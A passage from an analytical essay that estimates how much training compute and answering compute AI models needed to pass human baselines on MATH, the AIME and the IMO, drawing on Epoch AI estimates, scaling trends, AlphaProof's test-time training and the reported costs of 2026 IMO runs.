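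No estimate of training compute exists for o1, the first model to score above 90%. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from a model's test scores. This doesn't work for o1, because part of its score comes from generating longer reasoning before each answer. Epoch AI says only that OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

If that model was GPT-4o, o1's training compute can still be roughly estimated. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In a separate analysis, it judges that the extra training that turns a model into a reasoning model like o1 most likely added less than 20%. On those assumptions, o1 took between 3.8 and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

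| Marker and rule | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on MATH, majority vote | Minerva | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Published parameters and tokens |
| 40% on MATH, single attempt | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Second-hand reports |
| 90% on MATH, single attempt, unreleased | o1 | 3.8–4.6 × 10²⁵ | Assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o |
| 90% on MATH, single attempt, released | o1-mini | Probably below 10²⁵ | Small size |
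| Average AIME contestant, single attempt | o1-preview | No estimate | |
| Top 1% of AIME entrants, single attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No estimate; probably above 10²⁵ | Capability and Google's resources |

Training compute grew by a factor of 15 to 18, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, from Minerva to o1. It grew by a factor of only about 2, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, from GPT-4 to o1, a comparison that uses only single-attempt results.

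The factor of 2 is too small to trust. If GPT-4's compute was at the top of its range, o1 used about the same amount. The GPT-4o figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI estimated it from test scores. When Epoch AI tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Estimating training compute from test scores also gives too high a figure when a model does well because of clever training, since the method attributes the high scores to compute. Epoch AI therefore advises against using these estimates to study how compute affects test scores, which is what a comparison of crossings does.

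Among released models, GPT-4 scored 42% on MATH and took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenAI's later o1-mini scored 90.0%, and Epoch AI thinks it is small enough to have taken less than 10²⁵ FLOP. By these figures, the gap in training compute between 40% and 90% is negative.

This method doesn't work for the AIME because there are no compute estimates for the models that passed the average contestant, the top 10% and the top 1%, all of which were reasoning models.

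### Points per tenfold compute on the hardest problems

Another way to measure the gap is to look at how scores rise with compute across many models, as Epoch AI did for level 5 problems, the hardest in MATH. Scores rose by around 17 percentage points with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the compute used in a model's initial training on large amounts of text. At that rate, going from 40% to 90% takes 50/17 ≈ 2.9 tenfold increases, or nearly 900 times as much compute.

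This can only be an illustration, because the students who set the 40% and 90% markers answered problems from all five levels, and models score much lower on level 5 alone. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-4 got 21% on level 5 and o1-mini got 81%, while their scores on MATH as a whole were 42% and 90%. The gap between the two models is 48 points on the whole test but 60 on level 5, and a 60-point gain would take 3.5 orders of magnitude more training compute.

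The students' scores by level are unknown, so their results don't give human baselines for level 5. On level 5 alone, the student who scored 40% would presumably have done worse, while the medallist might have stayed close to 90%. In that case, the gap between their scores would be wider than 50 points.

The trend is also very noisy. Epoch AI's data include three models with almost identical training compute:

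| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |

Scores rose by 36 points in five months with no increase in compute. According to the trend, a gain that large should have taken 2.1 orders of magnitude more compute.

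Newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods, so the figure of 17 points per tenfold increase in compute probably includes some of the gains from better methods. Comparing models from the same family, which share most of their methods, reduces this problem. Llama 3 improved from 8% to 22% when Meta used 11 times as much compute, or about 13 points per tenfold increase. Llama 3.1 improved from 39% to 45% with 4.8 times as much, or about 9 points per tenfold increase. At those rates, a 50-point gain would take 3.7 or 5.7 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 2.9. These are only two pairs of models, but both suggest that compute alone raises scores more slowly than the overall trend implies.

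A straight line also fits poorly near the ends of the scale. A model at 95% can't gain another 17 points, and very weak models stay close to zero for a long time. Epoch AI's trend leaves out o1 and many other top-scoring models, so it provides little evidence about how models reached the highest scores.

### Standard deviations of human skill

The third method starts from differences in skill between people. It uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, from the Redwood Research post, that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human skill, or perhaps slightly more. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computation.

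If skill follows a normal distribution, the top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the median. At one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute, going from the median AIME entrant to the top 1% would take about 2.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 200. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the figure Greenblatt uses in his calculations, it would take 1.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of nearly 90.

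Part of the evidence comes from school and university admission exams. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. Greenblatt estimates that the two models differ by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute, which gives a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude.

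The rest comes mainly from reasoning models. Greenblatt finds that o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview on the AIME and in programming contests, and that o3 was better than o1 by about the same amount. On the 2024 AIME, o1-preview averaged 6.7 points, o1 11.1 and o3 13.7. In the human scores from the 2010 AIME, 6, 10 and 13 points correspond to about 0.3, 1.3 and 2.2 standard deviations above the median on a normal curve, which is roughly consistent with these estimates.

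OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 is plausible. But he thinks these increases were in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. That stage may be a small part of the total. If it made up 1% of o1's training compute, using ten times as much would add only 9% to the total, or 0.04 orders of magnitude, for a whole standard deviation of improvement. The rate of one standard deviation per tenfold increase therefore can't be applied to the total training compute of GPT-4 or Minerva.

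Greenblatt also considers faster rates. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the relationship between brain size and IQ in people suggests 2 to 6. At 4 standard deviations, going from the median to the top 1% would take only about 4 times as much compute. Greenblatt gives more weight to the evidence from language models.

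He also offers an estimate based on rank, in which a tenfold increase improves a model's rank among people by a factor of 20, so that the 2,000th best becomes the 100th best. He proposes this only for roughly the top quarter of people. Moving from the top 25% to the top 1% improves a rank by a factor of 25, which takes 1.1 orders of magnitude. The same move is 1.65 standard deviations, which takes 1.4 to 1.7 orders of magnitude at the rates above. Greenblatt expects ranks to be more accurate near the top of the human range, where he thinks standard deviations overestimate the speed of progress.

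Models improved faster on the AIME than either version predicts. The post assumes that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, so an increase of 2.3 orders of magnitude should take about two years. But models went from just above the average contestant to the top 1% in at most ten months. Either they gained more than one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, or effective compute grew unusually fast that year. The introduction of reasoning models makes the second explanation plausible.

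### Why the three methods disagree

| Method | From | To | Orders of magnitude | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First models to pass | 40% on MATH | 90% on MATH | 0.3 (single attempts) or 1.2 (from Minerva) | Operations in training |
| Trend on level 5 | 40% | 90% | 2.9 | Pretraining operations, with methods only partly held fixed |
| Standard deviations | Median AIME entrant | Top 1% of AIME entrants | 1.9–2.3 | Operations and better algorithms together |

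The third method covers a different test and a different range of skill, so its estimate could differ from the others even if all were exact. The first two methods cover the same 50 points, and their estimates differ mainly because developers improved their techniques between the two crossings. The first method does not count those improvements as additional compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly methods improve. They combined 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*, and assumed that it depends on training compute, *F*, as

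*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit from more compute and *b* the quality of the algorithms. They measured *k* by comparing models of different sizes that share the same training methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same score each year with *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute.

Ho and colleagues could measure *k* in only three families of models, all made by Meta, so their estimates are very uncertain. The estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year.

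The first two methods agree if we use the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, that algorithms improve sixfold a year. Minerva and o1 are 26 months apart, so algorithms would have improved by a factor of about 50. Multiplying this by the 15- to 18-fold increase in actual compute gives a factor of 750 to 900, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. The level 5 trend gives the same result, but such a close match is mostly luck. Using their lowest and highest rates instead gives a range of 1.2 to 4.9 orders of magnitude.

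Their capability scores also give an estimate for GPT-4 and o1, the two models that passed the markers on single attempts. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and o1 scores 2.28. To gain that 0.68 through compute alone, OpenAI would have needed *e*^(0.68/0.168), or about 57, times as much as it used for GPT-4. That is 1.8 orders of magnitude, compared with an actual increase of perhaps 0.3. The equivalent increase for MATH is probably larger, because the score covers many subjects and o1 improved especially fast in mathematics.

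### What reasoning training was worth

Reasoning training was the largest single improvement in methods between GPT-4 and o1. Epoch AI measured it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which OpenAI would have had to increase GPT-4o's pretraining compute to get the same result without reasoning training.

Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models to their pretraining compute. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model's score, and divided that amount by GPT-4o's compute.

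The gain can be calculated more simply from the trend of 17 points per tenfold increase in training compute. On level 5 problems, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-preview scored 68%. The 20-point difference equals 20/17 ≈ 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a compute-equivalent gain of about 15.

Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain is a factor of about 10 on MATH level 5, Mock AIME and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The plausible range is from 1, meaning no gain, to 100. Epoch AI found similar gains for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming this model is an earlier version of Claude with reasoning training added. The Claude results suggest that the training and the longer thinking when answering contributed about equally. On other tasks the factor may be close to 1, and about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

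The estimate of 10 is rough for several reasons. OpenAI has not confirmed which model it built o1 on. The compute figure for GPT-4o comes partly from test scores. Other improvements in methods between the older models and GPT-4o also affect the fitted curve, and Epoch AI thinks this could make the estimate too low.

Multiplying this tenfold gain by the sixfold yearly improvement from Ho and colleagues would probably count part of the gain twice, because their data extend past the introduction of reasoning models.

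Reasoning training also explains why the first method gives such a small number for single attempts. If reasoning training had the same effect as 10 times more training compute but used less than 20% more, OpenAI got most of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1 without a correspondingly larger training run.

### Smaller models that passed the same markers

The first model to pass a human baseline usually takes a lot of compute to train, and models that need less follow. The smaller version of Minerva, which also passed 40% by majority vote, has 62.5 billion parameters. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens and then on another 109 billion of mostly mathematical text. The formula gives 6 × 6.25 × 10¹⁰ × 8.89 × 10¹¹, or 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth of the larger version's compute.

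OpenAI had used almost the same amount of compute, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 5.2% on MATH. The smaller Minerva scored 27.6% even with a single attempt per problem. Training compute therefore explains almost none of the difference between the two scores.

On single attempts, smaller models took longer to catch up with GPT-4. Google's Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024, has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In Epoch AI's tests it scored 23% on level 5, slightly above GPT-4's 21%, so it would probably also score about 40% on the whole test. Gemma used a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and came out 15 months later, which is a reduction of about sixfold a year. This matches the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, although a single pair of models can't confirm a rate.

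DeepSeek-V2.5, released that September, is a clearer case. It scored 46% on level 5, and since the other four levels are easier, its score on MATH as a whole must be well above 40%. The model uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. It was trained on 14.2 trillion tokens, which gives a total of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-4's.

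The mathematics version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is a useful example for the 90% marker because the size of its training data is known. The general model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each further trillion tokens of mathematical training would add about 6% to that total. The mathematics version used roughly a fifth of the compute that o1 would have needed if OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. The Qwen model passed the marker only with Python and several attempts at each problem, which are easier conditions than o1's. OpenAI's o1-mini passed it on single attempts without tools, but its parameter and token counts are unpublished.

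DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, easily beat the average contestant on the 2024 AIME. If the model it started from was trained on as many tokens as Qwen2.5-72B, its training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-fiftieth of GPT-4o's. But it scored slightly below the average contestant on the 2025 exam, so its 2024 result may have been helped by exam problems in its training data.

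That model also learned from solutions written by DeepSeek's much larger model R1, a method called distillation. The small model's training compute leaves out all the compute DeepSeek used for R1, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate. Compute figures for small models are a good guide to how much compute a company needs to reproduce a skill once a stronger model exists, but not to how much anyone would have needed to reach that skill first.

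### Training compute behind the IMO medals

OpenAI and Google have not published the training compute of their gold-medal models, so the compute used to reach each medal level can't be compared directly. It can be roughly estimated from the growth of the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. If the IMO systems kept pace with the largest runs, their training compute grew about fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, in each 12-month step, from silver to gold and from gold to a perfect score.

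The silver-medal result at the 2024 IMO came from specialised systems and the gold-medal results in 2025 came from general language models, so a comparison between those years also involves a change of method. Counting parameters and tokens would also miss some of the training of AlphaProof, one of the 2024 systems, which continued to train during the contest.

More training compute also did not guarantee a better result. xAI's Grok 4 has the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, yet it averaged only 5 points on the 2025 IMO problems in the test by Balunovic and colleagues. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold level on the same problems that November. Its general-purpose base model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. This estimate excludes the later training on proofs, and the problems were already online by November,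 but neither is likely to account for a hundredfold difference.

Huang and Yang's pipeline took Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 from below bronze to gold without further training. The gap in training compute between those levels was therefore zero for both models, and all the extra computation went into answering the questions.

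## Counting the compute spent on answering

A developer pays for training once but pays for answering with every question. The formula for training compute counts about six operations per parameter for each token. A finished model no longer adjusts its parameters, which leaves only two of the six, so

answering compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens per attempt × attempts.

### What Minerva's votes cost

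Lewkowycz and colleagues let Minerva generate up to 512 tokens per attempt. One attempt by the largest version therefore took at most 2 × 5.4 × 10¹¹ × 512, or about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, plus the compute needed to process the prompt. The table applies the formula to all three model sizes.

| Parameters | Attempts per problem | Score on MATH | Most FLOP per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 billion | 256 | 25.4% | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
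| 62.5 billion | 1 | 27.6% | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
| 62.5 billion | 256 | 43.4% | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 540 billion | 1 | 33.6% | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 540 billion | 64 | 50.3% | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The largest version of Minerva passed the 40% marker by using 64 times the compute of a single attempt. Answering all 5,000 test problems this way took 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute Google used to train the model. Minerva would have had to answer about 73 million problems this way to use as much compute as its training did.

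The votes therefore used a tiny part of the total compute, but Minerva would not have passed 40% without them. GPT-4 passed 40% with one attempt per problem but took about eight times as much compute to train, so Minerva's training compute understates what it took to do that.

Extra attempts can also make up for a smaller model. The middle version took only an eighth as much compute to train as the largest, but with 256 attempts it scored almost ten points higher than the largest did with one. It used 30 times as much compute on each answer to do so. But the smallest version scored lower with 256 attempts than the middle version did with one, despite using 35 times as much compute on each answer.

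The gains from majority voting level off fairly soon. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that voting over 64 samples gave 97% of the accuracy they could get on MATH with a very large number. If that holds for the largest version of their model, unlimited samples would have raised its score by less than two points. Voting selects the model's most common answer, so once that answer is clear, more samples don't change the result.

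### One attempt can be long or short

Models allowed one attempt per problem can still use very different amounts of computation, because a model can write a few lines or a hundred pages before it answers. Epoch AI measured the difference with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has an optional mode called extended thinking. Switching it on multiplied the number of tokens the model wrote by 10 to 20, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Even without it, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With extended thinking, the newer model therefore wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens as the older one, although a results table would still list each model's answer as a single attempt.

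Epoch AI allowed Claude 64,000 tokens in one of its test settings. Minerva's 64 attempts at a problem totaled at most 32,768 tokens (64 × 512), so a later model's single attempt can be longer than all the attempts in Minerva's majority vote combined. Single-attempt scoring is stricter in one respect, since the model must settle on an answer without outside help, but it doesn't equalize the compute used to get the 2022 and 2025 scores.

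OpenAI ran its published tests of o1 at the highest thinking-time setting unless it stated otherwise. Its chart of single-attempt AIME scores shows accuracy rising steadily each time the compute per answer is multiplied by a constant factor. o1 already used a lot of compute to solve an average of 11.1 out of 15 problems on single attempts.

### What o1 gained from 64 and 1,000 attempts

On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved an average of 11.1 problems with one attempt per problem, 12.5 with 64 attempts, and 13.9 with 1,000. Both increases added 1.4 problems, but the first multiplied the number of attempts by 64 and the second by about 16, so the gain per doubling rose from 0.23 problems to 0.35.

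It would be odd for extra attempts to become more valuable as their number grows, so the change in method probably explains the apparent increase. OpenAI took a majority vote over the 64 attempts but used a learned scoring function to choose among the 1,000. A scoring function can pick a correct answer that appears only a few times, which a vote would discard. Some of the second gain therefore came from the scoring function. With it, the model might have solved 13 problems in far fewer than 1,000 attempts, but OpenAI published no results for numbers of attempts between 64 and 1,000.

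Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by 4 percentage points, o1-preview's by 12 and o1's by 9. Even with voting, GPT-4o solved only two of the 15 problems. Using extra attempts to pass a human baseline works best for a model that already finds the right answer fairly often.

OpenAI reported an even larger effect in programming. It entered a version of o1, trained further on programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' limits of 50 submissions per problem and ten hours. The model scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold cutoff. The second result depended on the contest's tests to find the programs that worked, so it resembles counting a mathematics problem as solved when any one of many answers is right.

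### How AlphaProof trained on a single problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof spent its computation differently at the 2024 IMO. Voting and scoring leave a model as it was, whereas AlphaProof changed its own parameters while it worked on a problem. Krywko (2025), in *DeepMind’s latest*, an article for Ars Technica, describes the method, which the developers call test-time reinforcement learning:

1. AlphaProof starts from a formal statement of the problem and generates a large number of variations. Some are simpler, some are more general and some are only loosely related.
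2. It tries to prove or disprove each variation with its usual search, guided by a neural network with a few billion parameters. Lean checks the results, so no person has to supply solutions.
3. The successful proofs become training data, and the network gets better at the kind of argument this problem needs.
4. The process continues until AlphaProof proves the original statement.

If the problem asks for a proof about every whole number *n*, a variation might ask only about even *n* or add a convenient assumption. Students who are stuck often practice on an easier version in the same way. Krywko reports that before the developers added this stage, AlphaProof did well on most contest problems but struggled with the hardest.

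Training of this kind took three days for each of the three problems AlphaProof solved. The system needed hundreds of TPU-days per problem, according to Krywko's account of the Nature paper. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and a TPU-day is one chip running at full capacity for a day. If a problem took 300 TPU-days over three days, about 100 chips were working on it at once.

If each chip does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 300 TPU-days are about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly 70,000 times the compute Minerva used to answer one problem with 64 votes, and about a thousandth of the compute Google used to train it. The operations per second are an assumption, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

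These operations adjust the network's parameters, so they would normally count as training compute. But each problem needs its own round of them, so they belong with the compute spent on answering. Counting only the compute that went into AlphaProof before the contest would leave out the operations that made its hardest solutions possible.

AlphaProof solved three problems at 300 TPU-days each, or 900 TPU-days in total. Those solutions earned 21 points, which would have been enough for a bronze medal without the seven points AlphaGeometry 2 added. The whole attempt presumably took more computation, because AlphaProof also worked on problems it failed to solve. Krywko adds that the developers consider the computation too expensive for most research groups.

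### Dollars and hours on the 2026 IMO

By 2026, running a language model on an IMO problem cost a few dollars or less. In Cline's unofficial test on that year's six-problem paper, Claude Fable 5's run cost $17.20, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost $3.23, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's gold-level run cost 12 cents, or two cents a problem.

Cline kept the best of several attempts but reported the price of only that one. If DeepSeek made four attempts, its gold-medal result actually cost closer to 48 cents. That is still very cheap, but anyone repeating the test would also pay for the discarded attempts.

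An investor feed reported higher costs for full marks on the same paper, along with running times. These figures came secondhand from another tester, so they are less certain than a tester's own account.

| Solver | Total cost | Total hours | Per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $51 | 2.5 | $8.50, 25 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | 3.8 | $3.33, 38 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | $31 | 17.4 | $5.17, 2.9 hours |
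| Contestant | – | 9 | 90 minutes |

The costs are three times Cline's for Claude Fable 5 and six times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exam and the models were the same, so most of the difference must come from the number of attempts, the length of the reasoning or the software around the models. The price therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model.

Nobody has published a dollar price for AlphaProof. At an assumed $1 per chip per hour, 300 TPU-days on one problem would cost $7,200, roughly a thousand times as much as these runs.

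### Hours, tokens or dollars

Hours are the right unit for judging whether a system could have sat the exam. Contestants get nine hours over two days. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished well within that total, while Kimi K3 took almost twice as long. A strict test would also apply the 4.5-hour limit to each day's three problems.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of effort because a company can finish sooner by using more chips. AlphaProof took three days per problem, 48 times a contestant's average of 90 minutes. But it used 300 TPU-days per problem, which is 7,200 hours of work by a single chip, or 4,800 times the contestant's average. The contest hours reported in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* likewise don't show how many chips OpenAI's 2025 system used.

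Token counts work well for comparing two settings of one model. Epoch AI measured extended thinking this way, and the result doesn't depend on prices or chip speed. But token counts are misleading when the models differ in size. Generating 512 tokens with the largest Minerva model took as much compute as generating about 4,400 with the middle-sized one.

Dollars allow comparisons between companies that don't publish the size of their models, and they are the natural unit for comparing a model with paid human work. A person working for nine hours would have to accept about $5.70 an hour to match the $51 run and 36 cents an hour to match Cline's $3.23, and very few people could do the work at any wage. But prices reflect profit margins and discounts, and they can fall without any change in the computation. A study of how much computation a level of skill requires should therefore use FLOP when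 the developer has published enough to calculate it.

### Crossing dates at a fixed budget

The date when models crossed each human marker depends on how much compute they were allowed per problem. The table gives the AIME dates for each limit on the number of attempts. The markers are again 10 points for the top 10% of entrants and 13 for the top 1%.

| Most attempts allowed per problem | o1's score in September 2024 | Top 10% passed | Top 1% passed |
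|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | September 2024 | By July 2025 |
| 64 | 12.5 | September 2024 | By July 2025 |
| 1,000 | 13.9 | September 2024 | September 2024 |

The July 2025 date comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's single attempts. These also count under the limit of 64, because a tester may use less than the limit. Lowering a limit can therefore delay a crossing but never make it earlier.

The limit doesn't change the top 10% date, because o1 cleared that marker on its first attempt, but it moves the top 1% date by up to ten months. OpenAI's statement that o1 had passed the USAMO cutoff also relied on the score of 13.9, which required 15,000 written solutions to a 15-problem paper.

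The table also shows how quickly the compute needed for a skill can fall. Reaching the top 1% took up to 1,000 attempts per problem in September 2024 and one attempt no more than ten months later. Compute probably fell by less than a factor of 1,000. For example, if Gemini used ten times as many tokens per attempt as o1, and each token took the same amount of compute, the total fell by a factor of 100.

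A limit in dollars works the same way. Suppose one attempt by o1 cost 50 cents. A limit of $1 per problem would buy two attempts, $32 would buy 64, and $500 would buy 1,000. At $500 per problem, the whole 15-problem paper would cost $7,500. A limit below $32 would rule out even the vote among 64 attempts, whose score fell just short of the top 1%.

The same spending limit per problem would be generous on MATH and tight on the IMO, so the limit should scale with the time people need. At 10 cents for each minute that OpenAI estimates top humans take, the limits are 10 cents for a MATH problem, $1 for an AIME problem and $10 for an IMO problem. All three full-mark runs in the investor feed fit within the resulting $60 limit for an IMO paper. Within the $1 limit for an AIME problem, o1 at 50 cents an attempt would have passed the top 10% in September 2024. The price of an attempt would have had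 to fall 500-fold for 1,000 attempts to fit within that limit.
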